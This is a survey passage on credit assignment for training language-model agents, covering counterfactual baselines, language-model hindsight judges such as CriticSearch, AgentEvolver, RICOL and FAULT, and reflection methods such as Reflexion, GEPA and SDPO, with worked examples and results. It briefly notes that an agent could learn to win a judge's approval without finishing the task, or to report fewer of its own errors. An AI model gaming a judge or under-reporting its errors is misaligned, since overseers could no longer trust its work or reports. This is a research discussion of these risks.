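| Where to branch | Credit rule | Correct answers |
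|---|---|---|
| Low hindsight score | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| High uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| High uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| Low hindsight score | AT²PO | 49.6% |
| At random | TreeHCA | 49.0% |
| No branching | Uniform | 47.5% |

Each row is a single run. Three training runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on HotpotQA, so the small advantage of hindsight over uncertainty could easily be chance. The 4.3-point gap between the full method and no branching is more convincing. TreeHCA also needs a reference answer during training, and the researchers tested it only on questions that have one.

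### Running the alternative

Other methods estimate an alternative outcome directly, without a hindsight probability. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masks a span of a model's reasoning and measures how much the probability of the answer drops. The larger the drop, the more weight that span's tokens get in training.

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), trains teams of language models with the same kind of leave-one-out credit as SHARP. In one setup, a "thinker" writes ideas and a "solver" uses them to answer. The solver also attempts the problem alone. If both attempts succeed, the thinker gets 0, because the solver would have earned the reward anyway. The thinker gets +1 if only the joint attempt succeeds and −1 if only the solo attempt does. As long as the solo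 attempt doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, it serves as a baseline for the thinker without adding bias. Mesnard and colleagues place the same independence condition on their baseline.

C3 makes the comparison for a single turn by replacing that turn with a substitute. This is closer to the advantage, which compares an action with the policy's other choices at the same point. CCPO instead compares the thinker's message with no message.

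## Credit as the verdict of a language model that has seen the result

A person can tell from the shopping agent's record that it opened the wrong product, without rerunning any of the episode. A large language model can read the record too, and its training text has already taught it how shops, search engines and computer programs usually work, which a small critic has to learn from thousands of episodes. Some researchers therefore use a language model as a hindsight judge, which reads a finished episode, usually with its outcome, and scores the individual steps.

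Judging also takes much less compute than continuing the episode many times from each step, because a judge can score every step in a single reading.

### From a finished episode to a number

The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the environment's replies. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also gives the judge the final score, and *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives it the correct answer to the question the agent was researching. In both systems, the judge labels each step good or bad. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), the judge writes advice for each step instead, and in *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it lists the agent's errors.

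A program then turns the judge's output into numbers, for example 1 for good and 0 for bad, and training combines these with the outcome reward. The outcome reward is still needed because an agent trained only on verdicts could learn to get good ones without finishing the task.

The main argument for showing the judge the result is that a step is easier to judge afterwards. A search that looked pointless may have found the fact that settled the question, or a sensible-looking one may have found nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues call the result privileged information, since it exists during training but not when the agent has to act. Giving it to the judge does no harm later, because the trained agent never needs it. Zhu and colleagues add that the final reward is the only judgement guaranteed to be correct, so they want every other judgement to be based on it. But a judge that knows the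 result may simply approve of whatever came before a success.

### CriticSearch: good and bad searches

CriticSearch trains agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. A frozen language model, in most runs the same size as the agent, judges each search. It labels a search good if the search contributed to the answer or returned partly useful information, and bad if the search was redundant, misleading, badly worded or aimed in the wrong direction.

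With $\ell_t = 1$ for a good search and 0 for a bad one, the credit for search $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = 0.25\,\frac{\ell_t}{\sum_k \ell_k + \varepsilon} + 0.75\,A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

The good searches in an episode share one unit of credit equally. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the judge, and 0.25 worked best for every model.

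Here is what the formula gives for two shopping episodes if the judge labels every step sensibly:

| Episode | Step | Label | Uniform credit | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Searches well | Good | +0.6 | +0.53 |
| | Opens a wrong product | Bad | +0.6 | +0.45 |
| | Goes back, opens the right one | Good | +0.6 | +0.53 |
| | Buys | Good | +0.6 | +0.53 |
| Failure | Searches well | Good | −0.4 | −0.05 |
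| | Opens a wrong product | Bad | −0.4 | −0.30 |
| | Buys it | Bad | −0.4 | −0.30 |

The good search gets almost none of the blame in the failed episode, but the wrong click still gets +0.45 in the successful one, because a bad label only withholds a bonus. Oddly, because good steps share the bonus, the same search gets a bonus of 0.25 in the failure, where it was the only good step, but 0.08 in the success, where it was one of three.

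The 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on four sets of questions shows how much the judge helped:

| Judge used in training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B, no correct answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B, with correct answer | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
| 30B, with correct answer | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

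Most of the benefit of showing the correct answer comes from Bamboogle, where the 5.6-point difference amounts to seven of only 125 questions. Zhang and colleagues write that the larger judge gave a higher average, but for this agent that is true only when Bamboogle is excluded. The averages on the other three sets rise steadily down the table, from 33.5 to 34.9, 35.5 and 36.6, which is a more believable picture of a modest gain. The 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 31.0 without a judge to 34.3 with a judge of its own size and 36.5 with the larger one.

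Part of the gain may come from more stable training. The run trained on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 of its 800 planned steps, and the researchers report results from its last checkpoint before the collapse. The run with the judge kept improving past that point.

The trained agents also searched less wastefully. In one example, agents had to determine whether Lloyd Corrigan or Percy Adlon began working in films first. An agent trained only on outcomes found Corrigan's debut with its first search and then looked it up again, while the CriticSearch agent went straight on to Adlon's. Both answered correctly, so a reward based only on the outcome would have been the same for both.

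To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had people rate the searches in 20 episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed about as often as an estimate based on ten continuations from each step, and labels that gave every search the episode's outcome agreed least. The sample is small, and the ratings measure which searches people consider useful rather than which ones changed the result.

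### AgentEvolver: a separate channel for the verdict

AgentEvolver is a larger system in which agents also invent their own training tasks and reuse past experience. Its credit method sends the whole episode and its score to Qwen-Max, a large commercial model, in one call. The rules for the labels depend on the score:

| Final score | A step is good if it | A step is bad if it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Contributed to the solution | Was irrelevant, neutral or harmful |
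| Zero or negative | Corrected or reduced an error | Caused, continued or failed to fix an error |

AgentEvolver's rules label the shopping agent's good search as good if the episode succeeds, but as bad if it fails, because the search didn't correct an error. CriticSearch's rules would allow the same label in both cases. AgentEvolver's labels keep some of the noise of uniform credit because a step's label can change with what the agent did later.

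A good step scores +1 and a bad one −1. Zhai and colleagues standardize these scores and the outcome rewards separately, so that the scale of one can't swamp the other. They then add them and credit each step with everything from that point on:

$$\hat{r}_t = \alpha\,\frac{\ell_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\,\hat{R}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \hat{r}_k$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the step's label, $\hat{R}$ is the standardized outcome, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the judge, usually 0.1. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the episodes' average labels, so that long episodes don't dominate.

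Adding later verdicts to a step's own blurs the difference between good and bad steps. Suppose four of ten shopping attempts succeed exactly as in the example, with one bad step out of four, and the other six fail with only bad labels. The mean $\mu$ is then −0.4. After subtracting it from each label and summing over the current and later steps, but before scaling, the four steps of a success get 3.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 1.4. The wrong click (2.2) gets more than the purchase (1.4) only because more good steps come after it.

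Zhai and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated phone and office apps, and on BFCL v3, which tests multi-turn tool use. The table gives success rates averaged over eight attempts per task for agents with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Training signal | AppWorld 7B | BFCL 7B | AppWorld 14B | BFCL 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 41.8 |
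| Verdicts only | 20.2 | 51.3 | 42.5 | 63.4 |
| Outcome only | 33.6 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 60.3 |
| Both | 38.4 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

Using both signals worked best everywhere. On BFCL the verdicts alone did better than the outcome alone, but the judge had seen the score, so the two signals aren't independent. The outcome is less reliable here than a test suite would be, because the agents trained on invented tasks and another language model scored their attempts, partly by comparing them with a reference solution. The gains also vary between task sets. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, adding the verdicts raised the smaller agent's success rate by 2.5 points, about half the gain in the table.

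The judge mainly sped up learning. On AppWorld, the 14-billion-parameter agent trained with the judge reached 90% of the outcome-only run's best performance in 40 training steps instead of 90. On BFCL, it took 20 steps instead of 60.

Giving the judge's verdicts too much weight improved early results but hurt final performance. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the larger agent succeeded on 45% of AppWorld tasks after 20 steps, versus 28% for the outcome-only run. But it finished at 43%, while the outcome-only run reached 55% and runs with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 reached about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the agent overfitted to the judge's labels. If so, the verdicts contain systematic errors that do more harm as training continues, not just noise that averages out.

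### RICOL: measuring the effect of advice

RICOL, short for retrospective in-context online learning, uses advice to calculate how much a step mattered, which a label of good or bad doesn't show. A second language model, the reflector, reads the episode from that step to the end, including the rewards, and writes advice for the step. RICOL then adds the advice to the agent's prompt and measures how the probabilities of the agent's possible actions change.

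The link to the advantage comes from a standard form of policy improvement. If an agent updates its policy $\pi$ to gain as much advantage as possible while staying close to its old behaviour, the new policy $\pi'$ is proportional to $\pi\,e^{A/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the update is. RICOL treats the advised agent as this improved policy and works backwards:

$$A(s,a) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right)$$

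The term $\log Z(s)$ is the same for every action. It makes the advantages average zero under the old policy, as advantages must.

Suppose the shopping agent is equally likely to open the right or the wrong product, and the reflector advises it to check the product's size first. With this advice, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are +0.47 and −0.92, and adding the constant 0.22 gives +0.69 and −0.69. Multiplying these by $\beta$, about 0.43, gives the true advantages, +0.3 and −0.3. Like COCOA, RICOL credits every available action, including the one the agent didn't take.

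But the size of the credit depends on how strongly the agent responds to the advice. If the same advice had moved the probabilities only to 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages would have shrunk to about ±0.09, although the products and their effects on success are the same. The theoretical support is also weaker than it looks. The paper proves that for any two policies there is some reward function under which the log-ratio is proportional to an advantage. But the theorem does not tie that reward function to the actual task, so it would hold for terrible advice too.

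The evidence that the estimates are accurate is therefore experimental. The researchers tested RICOL in a one-dimensional corridor, where an agent has to fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other, and where they could calculate the true advantages exactly. RICOL's estimates were accurate with about 10 episodes, while averaging returns needed about 1,000 for similar accuracy. Few credit methods for language models have passed such a direct test. However, the task is easy for a language model, since any model used as the reflector already associates keys with opening doors.

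The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, using GPT-4o mini as the reflector. RICOL needed about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a language model of similar size, and about a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. The trained agent also beat GPT-4o mini on all four tasks, so it did more than copy the reflector. Its final scores are partly due to a second stage of training, which used the environment's rewards instead of the reflector's credit.

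A comparison with reward-weighted regression, which trains on whole-episode rewards, better shows what step credit contributed. That method performed comparably only on the task where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time. On the others, it had too few successes to learn from.

Advice for a step worked better on that step than elsewhere. In a test with 1,000 episodes, the agent chose an expert's action 7.2% more often when it used advice on the episode that had prompted it than on a different episode. RICOL also tolerated some wrong feedback. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* reports a test with artificial feedback on whether to keep or change each action. Training still worked when only 70% of this feedback was right, compared with 50% for pure chance. But the researchers flipped the feedback at random, and a real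 reflector may repeat the same mistake.

RICOL needs a short list of possible actions because it has to compare the probabilities of all of them. A coding agent can write almost anything, so it has no such list. The researchers suggest sampling actions instead, but leave this to future work.

### FAULT: errors with evidence and prices

FAULT (self-diagnosis-guided terminal credit redistribution), from October 2026, uses a language model to find the errors and a regression on outcomes to set the penalty for each kind of error. The other systems give both jobs to the judge.

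For ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues first collected 2,880 episodes from early versions of a 4-billion-parameter agent. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, listed the mistakes in each episode, and the researchers sorted the errors into eight families and 25 specific types, such as returning to places the agent had already searched. They then fine-tuned the agent to write such diagnoses itself and did not use GPT-5.6 Sol after that.

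During reinforcement learning, each batch goes through four stages.

1. **Diagnosis.** After an episode, the agent reads its own record and the outcome. It lists up to five errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quote from that step. It does this three times per episode.
2. **Checking.** A program discards any error whose quote doesn't appear word for word in the step it cites. This catches invented evidence, but a real quote can still accompany a mistaken accusation. When the researchers applied the same check to GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses, 95.4% of the errors passed.
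3. **Pricing.** A logistic regression estimates how each type of error relates to failure.
4. **Penalty.** The prices determine a total penalty for the episode, which the program divides among the cited steps.

The regression models the chance that an attempt at task $q$ succeeds as

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(b_q + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big)$$

where $x_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$ per step and $b_q$ reflects how easy the task is. The fit takes the number of successes in each group as given and uses the error rates only to predict which attempts succeeded. This removes $b_q$, so an error doesn't look costly just because it is common on hard tasks. A type with a negative coefficient gets a price $w_k$ proportional to the coefficient's size, with the most expensive type at 1. All other types cost nothing. FAULT refits the prices every ten updates, using recent episodes.

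Leaving out some extra weight for the earliest error, the penalties are

$$P = \min\Big(\lambda \sum_k w_k x_k,\; 0.9\,\Delta R\Big), \qquad \delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_j h_j}$$

$P$ is the episode's total penalty, $\delta_t$ is the part assigned to step $t$, and $h_t$ is the sum of the weights of the errors cited at that step. $\Delta R$ is the gap between the rewards for success and failure. The cap ensures that when FAULT compares attempts at the same task, every step of a successful attempt scores higher than every step of a failed one. FAULT then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and adds a second comparison, taken from GiGPO, among steps taken in similar situations. The strength $\lambda$ falls to zero by the end of training, which leaves only the outcome.

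Suppose every attempt in a group searches well, opens the wrong product and buys it. GRPO provides no learning signal because all the returns are 0. If FAULT flags the wrong click with a weight of 1 and the purchase with a weight of 0.5, the error score is 1/3 + 0.5/3, or 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, the total penalty is 0.3, of which 0.2 goes to the click and 0.1 to the purchase. Subtracting each action's penalty from the average penalty of 0.1 gives the search +0.1, the click −0.1 and the purchase 0.

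By the same arithmetic, if FAULT failed to cite the wrong click, that click would get positive credit along with the search, even though it made the episode fail. Such misses are common. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's diagnoses found 56% of the errors on GPT-5.6 Sol's lists, counting by family, and 81% of the errors the agent reported were on those lists.

### How much signal, and in the right place?

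In about six out of ten groups in the ALFWorld runs, all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed. Zhu and colleagues count a group as usable if its credits differ by more than 5% of the average spread in groups with mixed results. By this measure, 95% of groups were usable for FAULT, 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO.

The 95% figure is based on differences in the error scores before FAULT turns them into penalties. Coverage based on the penalties it applied was 84.6% over the whole run and only 20% in the last 20 updates, as $\lambda$ approached zero. Coverage also doesn't depend on the credit being right, since random scores would make nearly every group usable.

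A better test is how well the agents learned. FAULT's fine-tuning on diagnoses gives it a head start, so the fairest comparison begins all three methods from the same fine-tuned checkpoint:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

On ALFWorld, FAULT solved 122 of 134 tasks, compared with 108 for GiGPO and 96 for GRPO. The difference is large, but each method was trained only once. The head start mattered about as much, since GRPO without it solved 49.3% of tasks. The WebShop comparison is less controlled because FAULT was trained on a score that rewards partly correct purchases and the other methods were not.

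FAULT did worse than both rivals on search questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that these episodes last at most four steps, so the final reward already comes soon after any mistake. But CriticSearch improved on outcome-only training in episodes just as short. The more important difference may be that CriticSearch's judge had the correct answer, whereas FAULT's diagnoses use only the outcome.

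To check whether the penalties fall on the right steps, the researchers had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed episodes without seeing the penalties and pick the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. They then ranked each episode's steps by penalty and averaged one divided by the rank of the chosen step, allowing an error of one step. A method would score 1 if it always gave the chosen step the largest penalty and 0.5 if it always ranked that step second.

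FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO scored 0.303 on its own 300 failures, and random ranking scored 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the chosen step in 82 of the 300 episodes. These figures measure agreement between two language models, which may share mistaken ideas about what went wrong. No one corrected the chosen steps and continued the episodes to see whether they would have succeeded.

Another of their tests needs no second judge, because ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to an impossible action, and such an action certainly wasted a turn. FAULT gave these actions 3.67 times the blame they would have received if it were spread evenly, compared with 0.48 times for GRPO and 0.57 times for GiGPO. Correcting these actions might not have saved the episode, but FAULT's penalties clearly identify at least one kind of waste that the outcome doesn't reveal.

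The researchers chose two episodes that show where the method works well and where it falls short. In one, an agent looking for lettuce returned to a fridge it had already searched, and never found any. That return got 82% of the penalty, and Qwen3.8-Max chose the same step. In the other, an agent tried three times to heat a tomato without success, then examined it, found it was still cold, and went on to finish the task. The failed attempts got 89% of the penalty, but the examination got another 10% even though it helped the agent recover.

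### What the prices mean

Zhu and colleagues describe the regression coefficients as predictive associations, not causal effects. For example, an agent that can't find the lettuce will keep returning to places it has already searched until it runs out of steps, so the repeated visits are partly a result of failing. The regression would give these visits a negative coefficient even if they did no harm.

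This type of error initially carried no penalty, because its coefficient in the first fit was slightly positive. After the first refit during training, it received the largest penalty of any type and continued to do so. By then the agent, the source of the diagnoses and the way FAULT calculated penalties had all changed, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. Keeping the initial penalties throughout gave a success rate of 89.6% on ALFWorld, only two tasks fewer than the full method. That run also removed the cap, so it doesn't show how much the refitting helps, but it gives little reason to think that accurate penalties are essential.

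### Judging oneself, inconsistency and cost

An agent that judges itself could learn to report fewer errors. To prevent this, FAULT never trains on the diagnosis text during reinforcement learning, so lenient diagnoses are not directly rewarded. The diagnoses still come from the same weights as the actions and could drift as those weights change, but they improved slightly over the run. The share of errors found, measured against the original teacher, rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

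CriticSearch and AgentEvolver avoid the problem by using a separate judge that doesn't change. It isn't clear that FAULT gains from using the agent as its own judge. The full method reached 91.0% on ALFWorld and a version with a frozen judge reached 82.8%, but that version also kept the penalty strength constant. With constant strength and the agent as its own judge, the score was only 79.1%. These runs differ in other ways too, so they can't show that a frozen judge is better, but they don't support the claim that agent and judge should learn together.

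Judges are also inconsistent. When Qwen3.8-Max labelled 48 of the failed episodes a second time, its choice was within one step of its first in only 75% of cases. FAULT's diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's choice 48% of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60%. Averaging three diagnoses reduces the effect of an occasional false error, because an error that appears in only one of them counts a third as much, but it doesn't help when all three report the same false error.

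The amount of computation depends mostly on how often the judge model is called. AgentEvolver needs one call per episode. FAULT generates three diagnoses for each of 128 ALFWorld episodes per update, or about 61,000 diagnoses over a full run. RICOL needs a separate call for every step, each covering the rest of the episode, so the amount of text grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

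Judging adds little training time when episodes are short. With a judge of the agent's own size, CriticSearch increased the time per training step from 68 to 80 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter agent. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the time fell from 115 to 111 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant searches. Using the 30-billion-parameter judge raised the larger agent's time to 141 seconds. Episodes in all of these runs had at most four searches and 4,000 tokens to read, whereas a typical coding episode has tens of thousands of tokens.

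## Credit as written advice: agents that reflect on their failures

Turning a diagnosis into a number discards most of its content. Suppose the shopping agent buys a 250-gram pack when the customer wanted 500 grams. A numerical penalty on the purchase makes that purchase less likely. The sentence "check the size on the product page before buying" also specifies what to do instead. Some researchers therefore keep the credit as written advice and show it to the agent before its next attempt.

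### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of learning for language agents. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and the score and writes a reflection on what went wrong. A memory holds the latest reflections, usually one to three, and the actor reads them before trying again.

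In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug next to a lamp on desk 1 and picked it up, but then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. After it failed, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The advice worked even though the agent had misdiagnosed its failure, since the order of the search made no difference.

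With up to 12 rounds of reflection, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without reflecting. On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 with a search tool improved from 39% to 51%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

Two ablations separate reflection from its surroundings. On HotpotQA, with the source text supplied, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points over showing the agent only its previous attempt. The other ablation used 50 hard programming problems in Rust:

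| Agent writes and runs tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection helped only when the agent could use tests to check whether its program worked, although each 8-point difference is only four problems. Bad tests also do harm. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%.

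### Retroformer: paying for advice that works

A model that hasn't learned to assign credit may write useless reflections. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent had to name a Teen Titans spin-off series. It answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but only the second is a spin-off. The reflection recommended roughly the same searches, and the agent repeated its mistake.

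Retroformer trains a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write the reflections, while the actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, stays frozen. A reflection on attempt $i$ earns the improvement in the return:

$$r = G_{i+1} - G_i$$

The first attempt ends before the model writes its reflection, so $G_i$ is the same for every reflection the model might write about it. $G_i$ therefore acts as a baseline, and only the next return distinguishes good advice from bad. Luck in the next attempt would also affect the reward, so Yao and colleagues turn off the actor's sampling randomness.

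| GPT-3 as actor | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Training the reflecting model helped most on ALFWorld, where the agent solved the remaining 21 tasks. With the same training, it solved only four more HotpotQA questions and one more WebShop task. Yao and colleagues suggest that verbal feedback suits WebShop poorly because finding a product takes a lot of exploration. Shinn and colleagues had stopped their own WebShop test after four attempts without improvement.

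This reward depends on whether a reflection is useful, so the advice about the mug would earn it as readily as a correct diagnosis. A later system, *AdviSD* (2026), trains an adviser for frontier models, and the adviser can also decline to give advice.

### Does the agent know that it failed?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that reported gains from self-correction often depended on access to the right answer. They asked models to review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, and in the other the model had to decide whether to change its answer.

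| Model and questions | First answer | Stops when correct | Decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy can't fall in the first version, because the model never replaces a correct answer. It can also rise through guessing alone. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program allowed two random guesses among the remaining options would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% the model reached.

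These are 2023 models, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current ones. The objection also matters less in training, where the agent normally has a score for every episode, than in deployment, where it may have no way to check its result.

### Reflection against simply trying again

Even with a reliable score, some of a reflecting agent's extra attempts would have succeeded without reflection. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to six attempts per task, with or without reflections. Both versions shared the same first attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks.

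| Model | MiniWoB: retry | MiniWoB: Reflexion | WebShop: retry | WebShop: Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be chance (95% interval 8 to 25 points), so reflection can help on WebShop after all. The other differences are six points or less, and reflection did slightly worse than retrying for one of the three models.

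Bai and colleagues then varied how often the agent saw its reflections, using GPT-4o mini on ALFWorld. The agent solved 102 of 134 tasks when it always saw them, 100 when it never did, and 109 when the program hid them a quarter of the time. When it always saw them, it solved 15 tasks that it had missed without them, but failed 13 that it had solved without them. A reflection commits the agent to one explanation of its failure, and if that explanation is wrong, retrying without it may work better.

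Their remedy, VEX², has a language model propose several strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed make-up purchase, VEX² kept the shade the agent had selected correctly and assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat retrying by 1.6 to 17 points in all six settings, though the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

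*Illusions of reflection* (2025) likewise reports that reflection raised pass rates for every model it covers, but that 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure. Simply telling the models to retry worked about as well as some forms of reflection.

### False lessons that persist

A wrong reflection stays in memory and can influence later reflections and actions. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines 16 ALFWorld tasks on which a Reflexion agent was stuck. None of the agent's 121 reflections named the correct target object. Without the memory, the agent could solve some tasks that it otherwise failed.

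Agents that store whole episodes have a similar problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent copies an error from a stored example and then stores the new episode, so the error spreads to later episodes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in agents that store reflections or rules.

In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Most of the effect disappeared when the record showed a different failed call, so the models were largely copying text. Replacing the call with a short diagnosis also helped, which supports reflecting in new words over keeping the raw record.

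The best answer to these objections comes from tasks with informative feedback. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms for optimization problems, and a judge explains why it rejected an attempt. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of 119 failed first attempts, compared with 67 for starting again. When the judge had rejected the method itself, the next attempt passed that check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without it. The reflecting agent also saw its earlier program, so the advice may not explain the whole improvement. Reflection didn't help GPT-6 Luna, which solved 75 problems within three attempts with it and 76 without it. Most of its failures were solutions that weren't good enough, and an agent can't tell from that feedback what to change.

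### GEPA: advice that has to pass a test

Reflexion's advice applies to one task and is lost when the agent's memory is cleared. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead writes lessons into the instructions that a system uses for every task of a certain kind.

GEPA runs the system on a few tasks and collects the records, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model reads these and rewrites one of the system's prompts. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. It then tests the prompts it has kept on a larger validation set and develops any that do best on at least one task there, which preserves a range of strategies.

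One prompt for a search system began as a single line asking for a query. The final version was a page long and included advice not to repeat the original question and to search for the wider region if the first document covered only a small parish.

The next table compares GEPA with GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task set, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

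| Task set | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, most clearly where a system benefits from a good search procedure. GRPO scored higher on AIME, perhaps because instructions can't supply mathematical skill. The comparison somewhat overstates GEPA's advantage, since GRPO barely raised the score on HotpotQA and lowered it on IFBench.

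Reflection accounts for only part of GEPA's results. On four of the task sets, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, while a version that used the same kind of reflection but always built on the best prompt so far raised it by only 6.1. GEPA also rewrites the system's prompts in turn, so reflection doesn't have to identify which part of the system caused the failure. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) had found that language models struggle to understand another model's failures. Testing every rewrite limits the damage, because a mistaken diagnosis usually wastes only a few attempts.

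### Training the advice into the weights

Other methods train the agent to act as if it had already read the advice. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, compare the model's predictions with and without feedback in its prompt. Their method, SDPO, gives each possible next token $y$ the credit

$$A_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

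where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. This is the log-ratio that RICOL uses, applied to single tokens. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The negative credit fell on the part of the code that set the upper limit and left the rest almost untouched.

On recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Giving every token in an answer the average of that answer's credits still beat GRPO, but token-by-token credit did better. So the feedback helped partly by adding information and partly by showing where the error was.

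The choice of feedback also mattered. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the model then tended to reproduce that attempt. SDPO depends on a capable model, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

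Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that comments tied to individual steps outperformed a reference solution by 5.3 points. A reference solution also pushes the model to change correct steps, because it words them differently. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the model can also learn preferences of its teacher that are unrelated to the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training the model's first attempts on the second attempts it makes after feedback.

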